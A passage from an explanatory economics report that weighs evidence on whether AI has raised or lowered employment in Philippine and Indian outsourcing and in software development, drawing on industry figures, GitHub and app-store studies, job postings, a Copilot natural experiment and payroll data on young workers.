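As the earlier arithmetic showed, Philippine jobs could rise while the world lost some, if the Philippines took work from other suppliers. The association's market-share figures allow a rough test. It says the country had 15% of the world's IT-BPM workers in 2022 and 17% in 2025. Dividing the Philippine headcounts by those shares gives a world total of about 10.5 million in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2025. That is a rise of 6%, while the Philippine workforce grew by 20%.

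If the Philippines had kept its 15% share of the world's outsourcing work, it would have added about 100,000 workers instead of 320,000. By these figures, roughly two-thirds of the growth since ChatGPT's release came from taking a larger share of that work. Because the shares are rounded to whole percentages, the true portion could be anywhere from about a third to all of it. The association's 2023 overview put the Philippine share at 16 to 18%, which would mean the share has grown little or not at all. Still, the association now presents the larger share as an achievement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made the world buy much more outsourcing.

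Contract data are consistent with this. Jones (2026) reports in *Index Insider* that the annual value of BPO contracts fell by 14% in 2025, with declines in all three world regions that the research firm ISG tracks. Signs of stabilisation appeared only late in the year. An industry can grow while new contracts shrink if its existing clients send it more work, which the Philippine executives put first in their survey.

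Among other supplier countries, South Africa gained jobs, while Jamaica is trying to win back about 10,000 that it has lost (Sharma, 2026). Jamaica's industry body recalled its founding president in July 2026 to lead the effort. One would expect gains in some English-speaking countries and losses in others if clients were moving a fairly stable amount of work around, but currency, pay or local politics could also explain either case.

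The largest pool of work that could move offshore is still in the client countries. North American buyers account for 65 to 70% of the Philippine industry's business, so perhaps 50,000 of the jobs it added in 2025 serve them. The United States has well over 2 million customer service representatives, so even if all 50,000 jobs had come from there, American employment in the occupation would have fallen by only about 2% as a result. Two or three years of such moves would equal the 5% fall that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects over the next decade. American job counts do not show whether a lost position went to Manila or to software, so a decline would not show which had happened without figures on how many contacts each country's agents handle.

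### India and the large outsourcers

India's industry is bigger, and its totals are even harder to use. KPMG's *The Indian IT-BPM sector Q3FY26* (2026) reports that about 6 million people worked in the country's technology and AI sector in 2025, a broad group that includes far more software staff than call-centre agents. Tech Observer (2026) quotes an executive who puts IT-BPM revenue above $254 billion in 2025 and repeats a projection of $350 billion for 2026. Growth of 38% in one year is not credible, and the projection is probably an old target. If the 2025 figure is roughly right, revenue per worker is about $42,000, twice the Philippine level. Indian growth is therefore better evidence about software than about customer service.

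Indian IT services firms had about 57,000 open positions in September 2026, the most in 18 months, according to figures from the staffing firm Xpheno in Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026). Nearly 60% were for mid-senior or senior staff. These openings may not add jobs, because firms also advertise to replace people who leave, and they equal about 1% of employment in the wider sector. Data on individual firms are a better test of whether employers are shifting their hiring to India.

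KPMG's *The Indian IT-BPM sector Q4FY26* (2026) lists as one of the sector's difficulties that clients want to pay for results now that AI raises productivity. This is an example of pass-through, in which productivity gains reach clients as lower prices. The United States buys half of India's software services exports, so a handful of large American buyers can press for price cuts.

Employment at the big international suppliers is rising slowly. Avasant's *Business Process Services*, which tracks large providers, reports that they added 5,200 staff in the second quarter of 2025 and 8,500 in the third, as revenue rose by 1.2% and then 3.4%. Both staff increases are small compared with Concentrix's workforce alone. Profit margins fell from 12.1% to 11% and then to 10.7%. If suppliers were keeping the savings from AI, margins should have widened, so this is mild evidence that clients or employees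 are getting them. Avasant attributes the first and larger fall to higher wages and delayed projects.

### Pay, the peso and American politics

Other factors were making Filipino workers cheaper for foreign clients over the same period. Average pay in the official IT-BPM survey fell by 13.3% in 2021, from about 508,000 pesos to 440,000. Hiring many junior workers may have lowered the average without anyone taking a pay cut, but the average worker still cost clients less.

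The exchange rate probably mattered more. A dollar bought roughly 49 pesos in 2021 and 57 in 2024, so a worker on an unchanged peso wage became about 14% cheaper for an American client. If labour is 70% of the cost of a case, as in the earlier example, that cost falls by almost 10%, nearly the same as from a 15% productivity gain. But a weaker peso, unlike a productivity gain, does not reduce the number of workers needed for each case. With a pass-through of 0.8, employment would rise by about 8% at an elasticity of 1 and by 24% at an elasticity of 3. Peso wages rose in those years and used up some of this advantage, but even half of it would rival any effect that AI is likely to have had.

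American politics, by contrast, works against growth in outsourcing jobs. Punongbayan points to the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which has support from both parties, and to proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, to bring customer service back to the United States. Even if neither becomes law, a client that expects restrictions may put off opening a new site in Manila, which would appear as slower growth in the association's figures. AI and the threat of these rules became serious at about the same time, so either could equally well explain weak growth in 2026 or 2027. Punongbayan suggests studying the chilling effect of the proposed rules separately, which would be possible if, for example, clients outside the United States kept expanding while American ones held back.

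### Because of AI, despite it, or neither

The timing is evidence against AI having caused the growth, because employment grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 and growth slowed as the tools spread through the industry. Harrington's explanation, that AI makes distant agents easier to understand, fits the evidence better than Slok's, because most of the recent growth seems to come from a larger share of the world's work rather than from growth in the total market. However, a weaker peso would produce the same pattern, and the available figures do not separate its effect from AI's.

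The opposite claim, that the industry is growing despite losing jobs to AI, relies on the slowdown in 2025, the lower target and revenue that grows faster than staff. All three would be expected if AI were starting to replace workers, but also if the post-pandemic surge had ended and the association had given up an unrealistic plan.

A rough calculation shows why national totals cannot reveal whether AI raised or lowered employment. Suppose AI made every worker in the call-centre segment 4% more productive, about what Ni and colleagues estimated for agents who used Alibaba's assistant. With the same labour share and pass-through as before, employment would fall by about 30,000 at an elasticity of 1 and rise by about 45,000 at an elasticity of 3. Neither change would be detectable, because the highest and lowest of the three trend predictions for 2025 differ by 190,000.

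With a 15% gain for everyone, the range widens, from a loss of about 110,000 jobs to a rise of 170,000. The loss would be hard to distinguish from the end of the pandemic surge. The rise is possible only if the industry would have grown by just 3% a year without AI, more slowly than in any of the three trends, and if Philippine suppliers had an AI advantage over their rivals. Ordinary growth with a small AI effect in either direction fits the totals at least as well.

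## Whether demand for software keeps pace with cheaper code

Software leaves a better public record than outsourcing does. Programmers store much of their work on GitHub, app stores show when each program appeared and how many people tried it, and job sites count vacancies every day. Researchers can use these records to follow AI's effect from the writing of code to the use of the finished program, and the effect gets smaller at almost every step.

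### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Narayanan and Kapoor took their GitHub figures from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The paper combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its coding assistant, Copilot, to compare three generations of tools. *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types. *Interactive agents*, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer watches. *Autonomous agents* work on a task independently and return a finished change.

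Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier. They looked a year back because many people working at the same time as the adopters were probably using AI privately, which would have made the comparison misleading. Developers also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the comparison developer had to have submitted work on the matching day. The researchers then measured how much each developer's output had changed from its earlier level after 21 to 30 weeks, and compared the changes within each pair.

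As a check, they ran the same comparison for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on the number of commits (sets of changes that a developer saves to a project). Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that whole rise occurred because developers adopted Docker during busy periods, the same timing effect would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

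| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

Developers produced eight times as many lines of code and 20% more releases with interactive agents alone, and 17 times as much code and 30% more releases with all the tools together. Narayanan and Kapoor popularized a mismatched pairing of eight times as much code with 30% more releases. The table's last column adds up effects on different groups of developers, so it does not describe anyone the researchers followed from start to finish.

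The estimate for releases is the weakest in the table. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the effects of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Autonomous agents could not publish a release themselves, so their effect is set to zero in the 30% estimate.

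The study's averages count each developer equally, and the least active gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active. The developers who write most of the world's software have therefore probably gained less than the average. However, everyone in the study adopted their tool by the end of 2025, and newer models may have larger effects. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

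### What holds releases back

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The version that best fits the autocomplete results has an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, so extra code can replace very little of the later human work. By these estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, which is no more than autocomplete achieved. Agents do better than the model predicts because they also help with later stages, for example by preparing changes for review.

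The limit on releases therefore depends on how many of the steps toward a release AI can do. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI is still bad at them. Better models could remove these bottlenecks, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main ones to remain however much AI improves. The study cannot settle the disagreement because it measures where work slows down, not why.

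### Why lines of code do not measure demand

Customers pay for what a program does, so a 17-fold rise in code doesn't show that demand for software has grown as much. A longer program is often worse, because somebody has to review and maintain the extra code. Coding agents tend to write more lines than a task needs, and developers discard much of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset of volunteers' sessions in which 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits.

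The choice of unit also changes how much demand has to grow to keep employment level. Total output would have to rise as much as each developer's output has, which is 17-fold in lines of code but 30% in releases. Neither is a good measure of what customers want. A release can be a new product or a spelling fix, and a company can publish an app that nobody uses. The closest public measure of demand is how much people use new software.

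### More new apps, but no more use of them

The monthly numbers of new public projects and accepted pull requests across GitHub grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated from early 2025, at about the time coding agents appeared. Pull requests accelerated more, as expected from the study of individual developers. By early 2026, over 5% of all public commits listed Claude Code as an author. The true share is probably higher, because developers often commit AI-written code under their own names.

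App stores show a similar rise. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps each month up to spring 2026, leaving out those from large companies such as Apple and Google, as these apps often come pre-installed.

| Store | Before coding agents | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 a month (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 a month (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 |
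| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 a month (2023) | about 13,000 |

SourceForge, a fourth marketplace that distributes older kinds of desktop software, had no increase. Chrome extensions began to rise in 2024, before agents were widely available, perhaps because autocomplete was enough for such small programs.

The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. Total use was about the same in 2024 and 2025 for Apple and Google, and it continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

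Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, not even a wider choice of niche products. That may be slightly too strong. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more new apps reached at least a small audience. Some users may have found an app that suits them better. But total use did not rise, so these apps must have taken attention from other new ones.

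The researchers offer two explanations but cannot tell which is right. The additional apps may be poor because their makers did not use the time they saved on coding to test and improve them. Or good apps may go unnoticed because users' attention and the top places in search results do not grow with the number of apps. Three months is also a short time for a new app to become popular.

Consumer apps are a bad place to look for a price effect, because most are free and cheaper development cannot lower their price. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the growth to come from business software, which the study does not cover.

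### No firm estimate of the elasticity

The argument that AI could raise employment depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand for software, but the main participants in the debate do not estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the history of programming that this demand is highly elastic. The 0.25 in Demirer and colleagues' model describes how code and human effort combine in production, so it does not measure how buyers respond to lower prices.

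Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, write in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that "it is not clear which world we live in", one where demand for coding is elastic or one where it is not. They think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.

Estimating how demand responds to cheaper code requires a price and a quantity, and both are hard to measure. Software that a bank builds for itself has an internal cost but no market price, and if projects become cheaper, the bank may make them more ambitious. The quantity depends on what is counted. The supply of apps on Apple's store at least doubled in little more than a year, so demand looks very elastic when measured by the number of apps, but it did not respond at all when measured by the number of ratings. An estimate for business software would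 require data on what companies spend and how many useful systems they get for the money, and neither is available from public sources.

Programmer employment can be counted without defining a unit of software, though other factors also affect it. If cheaper code is creating enough demand to outweigh higher productivity, programmer employment should be growing faster than it otherwise would.

### Programmers compared with their colleagues

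Crane and Soto classify workers by skill rather than job title. They use a US Department of Labor database that rates how important programming is to each occupation, and call everyone in an occupation above a cut-off a "coder". By this definition, there are about 5.7 million coders, or 3.7% of American workers. Software developers make up a little over a third of them. The rest are mostly other computing workers, such as web developers and network administrators, along with some statisticians and physicists.

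In the government's monthly household survey, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year from 2015 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 1% a year from then until January 2026.

The slowdown could have come from weaker growth in the industries that employ coders. Interest rates rose in 2022, people spent less online as the pandemic ended, and the cryptocurrency market crashed. Crane and Soto therefore estimate how many coders there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as the rest of the staff in each industry. They leave coders out of the comparison group because a fall in coders would otherwise lower its growth too.

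Suppose that 60 of every 100 coders work for software contractors and 40 for banks. If contractors' other staff grow by 5% in a year and banks' other staff do not grow, the expected growth in coders is 60% of 5%, or 3%. If the number of coders grows by only 1%, the 2-percentage-point shortfall reflects employers shifting away from coders in particular, not the growth of either industry.

Measured this way, coders were already falling behind by about 1 percentage point a year before ChatGPT, and fell behind by a further 3.2 points a year afterwards. Over three years, 3 points a year adds up to about 500,000 jobs, or 9% of the group. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of workers least exposed to AI and found no significant change in most versions, so the result for coders probably doesn't come from the survey or the general economy.

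They caution that the 500,000 are not jobs that AI eliminated. Many people who would have become coders took other work, and some may use their coding skills in management. Hiring for product managers, who decide what a software team should build, is consistent with this. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that product managers' share of American hiring across five main product roles, including engineering, rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. If some product managers now do work that engineers used to do, part of the gap reflects a change in titles.

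Another limit of the method matters more for the argument about demand. Crane and Soto tested the method on past technologies, including the cash machine. If bank tellers had kept their share of bank staff after 1980, their numbers would have grown dramatically. Instead they stayed flat, and the method correctly identifies this as a technology replacing tellers. But it counts all the growth in branches as industry growth, including the part that cash machines made possible.

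The same problem would arise in software. If cheaper code helps a software company win customers and hire more sales staff, the benchmark for coders rises and its coders appear to fall further behind. A gap of 3 points a year could therefore exist even if AI had increased the total number of coders. Crane and Soto show how far employers have moved away from coders relative to other staff, but not whether extra demand has offset that shift.

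### How much of the gap is due to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimate but think the situation is probably healthier than it suggests, because the method misses self-employment and AI makes it easier to start a business. Crane and Soto do not discuss this. The household survey does include self-employed people, but the researchers scale its results to a payroll total that leaves them out. To close the gap, self-employment would need to have absorbed about half a million coders in three years.

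The choice of occupations makes a bigger difference. When Crane and Soto halve the group, keeping only the occupations where programming matters most, the extra shortfall drops from 3.2 points a year to 1.2. Software developers and computer programmers make up about nine-tenths of that smaller group. Also leaving out 2022 and 2023 turns the shortfall into a gain of 1.7 points. Removing software developers from the full group instead increases the shortfall to 4.2 points. Crane and Soto did not expect their result to hold under every definition, since smaller samples are noisier. But all these tests suggest that software developers have done better than other people who program.

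The hiring boom before 2022 is another possible cause. If technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, they would have hired fewer afterwards even without AI. Comparing coders with their colleagues accounts for this only if firms over-hired everyone in the same proportion. Crane and Soto respond that coder employment in late 2022 had only returned to its pre-pandemic path, so there was no obvious excess. They also find that total employment in coder-heavy industries is now about where it would be if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate.

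The government's survey of employers casts further doubt on Crane and Soto's estimate. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, their results imply that their benchmark kept growing by almost 6% a year after ChatGPT's release. The employer survey, which has a far larger sample, shows total employment in a similar group of industries falling by 1% a year. Coder numbers in these industries were flat, so other staff can't have grown by 6% while the total fell. A constant error in the benchmark would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the benchmark's growth slowed by less than 3 percentage points, while growth in the survey total slowed by about 5. The comparison is rough, because the survey total includes coders and the two groups of industries differ slightly. But if the employer survey is closer to the truth, the general slump in the technology industry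 explains more of the slowdown in coder employment than Crane and Soto estimate.

A change in tax law may have affected coders more than their colleagues. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' pay, over several years, which made developers more expensive in the short run. Studies disagree about whether companies cut research as a result. Crane and Soto point out that the shortfall also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

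The timing does not fit an AI explanation neatly either. A statistical test for sudden changes dates one break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, though Crane and Soto suspect that the test does not separate the end of the pandemic from the effect of AI. In their chart, the gap widens mainly from mid-2024. Autocomplete and chatbots were in wide use by then, but coding agents were not.

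If companies had wanted the same amount of programming as before, output per coder would have had to rise by 10% to produce the 9% gap in employment, and by more if they had wanted more software. By Amodei's guess, even AI developers had gained only about 5% by mid-2025. An average gain of 10% across 5.7 million people, many of them outside the technology industry, is therefore unlikely for most of the period in which the gap opened.

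Firms may have cut staff and hiring before the gains from AI arrived. Crane and Soto note that a company that expects AI to do more work soon may stop hiring now, because dismissing people later is expensive. This fits an executive survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, in which 21% of respondents had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI already in use. Companies that expected too much would have to start hiring again.

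Pay shows little sign of a shortage or a glut of software engineers. Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though a shift towards older and better-paid staff could hide a fall. Advertised pay for software jobs rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. This modest rise suggests that employers were not competing hard for engineers.

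### Job postings since 2025

Vacancies react faster than employment, so they should show a recovery in demand first. The 2022 boom was unusual for software, the only field in which postings on Indeed more than doubled, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By February 2025, there were about 35% fewer software postings than five years earlier, while postings for all jobs were 10% higher.

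Indeed Hiring Lab dates the recovery in US software job postings from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. By June 2026 these postings had grown by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes several earlier readings in its public FRED database, under *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

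| Date | Software postings (February 2020 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| 24 February 2025 | about 63 | implied by Indeed Hiring Lab's growth figure |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 2026 | 72.5 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

The size of the rise in postings depends on the starting date, because postings were still falling quickly in February 2025. The rise is about 10% from 7 February and almost 15% from the launch of Claude Code. Most of it came in the first year, and postings grew by only about 2% between the end of February and June 2026.

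The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most job postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but they recovered the most in the last of those four years. Indeed Hiring Lab says the recovery's coincidence with coding agents "cannot be ignored", but notes that correlation does not prove cause. The recovery could mean that AI has begun to raise demand for the people who use it. It could also be a simple rebound, since the jobs that had fallen furthest had the most room to recover, and the decline began before ChatGPT.

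The recovery is also narrow. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some overlap. Some of the AI jobs may exist because companies are adding AI to their products, rather than because code is cheaper. Burleigh (2026), in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*, quotes Indeed's Svenja Gudell as saying that developers with AI skills now earn a premium, while traditional developers have a harder time finding work.

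The shift towards senior staff extends well beyond software. Senior job postings across the American economy rose by 19.2% from January 2025, while junior and mid-level postings each fell by about 4%, according to Eastmoney's *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Glassdoor and Indeed. Coding agents therefore cannot be the only reason software companies prefer experienced people, though they may add to the losses among young developers.

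### Whether the rebound has continued

Software development postings on Indeed had not returned to normal by 14 August 2026 and were much weaker than postings across the whole market, according to Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*.

The most recent figures suggest that growth in engineering openings has stopped, at least in technology companies. In November 2026, Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about the industry, published data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology firms worldwide. The number of open engineering roles grew by 29% during 2024 and 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% over the past year. There were fewer in November than in March.

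TrueUp and Indeed measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Indeed covers all kinds of American employers, including banks and manufacturers that build their own software. TrueUp covers only technology firms but counts their openings worldwide. Demand could be flat at technology companies and still be growing at other employers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But both sources show that growth had slowed by the spring of 2026.

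Hiring has been weaker than job openings. Rachitsky also uses data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks the careers of 124 million professionals. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022, and the number has fallen every year since the peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%.

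Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are becoming harder to find. But the openings are global and the hires are American, so a simpler possibility is that companies are filling more of their engineering jobs in other countries. Software work could then be growing while American hiring shrinks. Companies may also leave advertisements up without a firm plan to hire. And total employment can grow even while hiring falls, if fewer engineers leave and need replacing.

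A weak economy does not obviously explain the stall in engineering openings, which stopped growing just as the rest of the job market improved. In 2025, software postings were recovering while American employers advertised fewer jobs overall. By October 2026, total job openings in the United States had reached 7.7 million, the highest in more than two years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026).

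Rachitsky sees a hopeful sign in openings for recruiters at technology companies, which have nearly quadrupled since mid-2023, because firms usually hire recruiters before they expand. But the same data show that most of the growth in technology jobs is now outside software, so the new recruiters may not be looking for engineers.

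## What happens to hiring when firms adopt AI

National job counts mix AI's effect with everything else that has happened since 2022. Firms that buy AI tools early are often growing faster to begin with, so comparing them with firms that did not buy can also mislead. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which firms got the tools first. Two economists found a close substitute in the timing of software contracts.

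*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 companies that already paid GitHub to store and manage their code when it launched a business version of Copilot, its coding assistant, in January 2023. The companies employ 45 million people, including about 38% of American programmers. On average, they are 47 years old and have about 8,300 staff. The data on hiring and departures come from Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories largely from LinkedIn profiles. Raymond, of MIT, also co-wrote the support-agent study. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

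### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Engineers at a large company cannot install a new tool without approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers. It is hard to get all of these people to review a product outside the normal schedule. But they were already involved in reviewing the company's GitHub contract at fixed intervals, usually once a year, so adding Copilot then was much easier.

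Raymond and Dillon used firms' review dates as they stood in December 2022, before Copilot for businesses existed. A firm due for review in March 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot seven months before a firm due in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Economists call this a *natural experiment* because the timing of the reviews serves as a substitute for random assignment. Each month, they compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot.

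The method assumes that firms with early and late reviews would otherwise have hired similarly. The two groups had similar staff mixes, hiring rates and industries, but the firms with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales teams had signed the biggest customers early in the year. The results barely changed when the researchers let firms of different sizes and industries follow separate trends.

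The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot. If companies set hiring budgets at the same time of year as their reviews, a review might come just before an unrelated hiring cut. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. After the launch, hiring of accountants did not fall following a review, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

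### How a 7.6% fall becomes 29%

Twelve months after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for one. Technical workers here means people in eight roles, including software, data and cybersecurity engineers. The 7.6% is an average across all the reviewed firms, including some that would have bought Copilot anyway and others that still had not bought it a year later. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the roughly one-fifth of firms that adopted because of the review, so hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than 7.6%.

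Raymond and Dillon calculate this larger effect from quarterly data, with hiring measured in logarithms. After four quarters, log hiring at reviewed firms was 0.073 lower and adoption was 21.5 percentage points higher:

0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 0.34

A fall of 0.34 in the logarithm of hiring is a 29% fall in hiring (1 − e^−0.34). A firm that hired about 55 technical workers a quarter would hire about 39 after adopting Copilot. The monthly data show a similar fall of 34%.

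The 29% is much less certain than the 7.6%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, though its range is wide, from under 1% to about 14%. Dividing by about a fifth also multiplies any error by about five. If something other than Copilot caused two points of the 7.6% fall, the estimate for the adopting firms would be roughly ten points too high.

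Firms do not appear to have pushed technical workers out. Departures were 2.9% higher after a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Total technical headcount was 1.6% lower, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

Headcount could look steady while hiring fell because the missing hires were a small share of the workforce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut means 16 fewer hires over a year, or about 2% of the technical staff, which is close to the 1.6% that the researchers estimated. They calculate that the shortfall would need to last about two years before their data could detect it in headcount, so headcount after one year would probably not show Copilot's effect.

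A year after the review, the firms were also advertising about 14% fewer technical jobs, and each advertisement stayed up for about as long as before. This suggests that the firms wanted fewer people, because advertisements would have stayed up longer if suitable candidates had become harder to find.

### The junior jobs that disappeared

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read LinkedIn descriptions of technical jobs that began before Copilot's launch and estimate what share of each job consisted of coding tasks such as writing, testing and debugging. The average share was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and physical products.

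Hiring fell for junior workers in coding-heavy roles, but it did not fall more for junior workers or coding-heavy roles overall.

| Group | Change in quarterly hiring, all reviewed firms | Change at firms that adopted because of the review | 95% range for the adopting firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
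| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The 40% fall for junior software engineers is the clearest result for any single group, but its range of uncertainty only just includes zero. The estimates for the other groups are too imprecise to show much on their own. The difference between junior and experienced hiring is better established, because Raymond and Dillon also compared the two within the same firm and role. Before Copilot, 72% of the firms' junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. The researchers estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52%.

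Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers but became more selective. In the second half of the year after a review, new recruits to these jobs had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of jobs they filled with their own staff did not fall.

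The researchers also tested whether Copilot moved work to India, where many of these firms employ engineers. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code and helps with English should make distant engineers more useful, as in Harrington's argument about call centres. But offshore teams often get well-defined coding tasks, which are the easiest to automate. Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in firms' home countries. The study found no sign of a shift to India but can't rule one out, because the true effect there could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third.

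### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. It is a coincidence that this matches the estimated effect of Copilot on adopting firms, because the first figure includes every cause and every firm. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of the slump under three assumptions:

- If every firm had the average effect of a review, Copilot explains 10% of the fall.
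- If it reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of a review, it explains 19%.
- If it reduced hiring by the same proportion at every firm that adopted it, it explains 51%.

The last assumption is the weakest, because firms that bought Copilot early may have used it differently from other firms. Even if it holds, about half of the slump had other causes, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

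The results suggest that cheaper code did not create enough new work in the first year to keep these firms hiring at their previous rate. This is evidence against a strong demand response in the short run, but it is little evidence about the long run, when Crane and Soto think a strong response is more likely. At the time, Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Such tools had done little to raise the number of releases, so software had not become much cheaper to deliver.

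The data stop in June 2025, before the business versions of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor came out. Agents that finish whole tasks could replace more junior work, or start to replace experienced work. The study also covers only large, established firms. Raymond and Dillon point out that smaller firms might respond to cheaper software by expanding faster. Junior engineers whom the large firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones, which would make the national job loss smaller than the firm-level estimates imply. But if firms with Copilot won customers from competitors, those competitors may have cut jobs too, and the national loss would be greater.

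### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026. The title compares young workers, who may give an early warning of AI's effects, to the birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. The study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026.

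The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

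Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

The two occupations most relevant to outsourcing and software follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the study's figures every month. In July 2026, it showed that employment since ChatGPT's release had fallen a lot for software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen slightly for the next-youngest group and grown for older developers. Employment of customer service representatives had fallen noticeably up to age 30 and grown above that age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in draft slides from January with data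 up to September 2025, put the fall for the youngest developers at 20% and reported similar findings for customer service.

As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the change came through hiring. Employers took on fewer new people, and young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before. The rate at which they left fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed occupations, but the data omit bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

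### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their strongest evidence that it did comes from Anthropic's data on whether users in each occupation tend to hand whole tasks to its Claude models or work on them with the model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users mostly handed over the task. Where users mostly worked with the model, employment of young workers had no clear relationship with AI use, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changed the results little.

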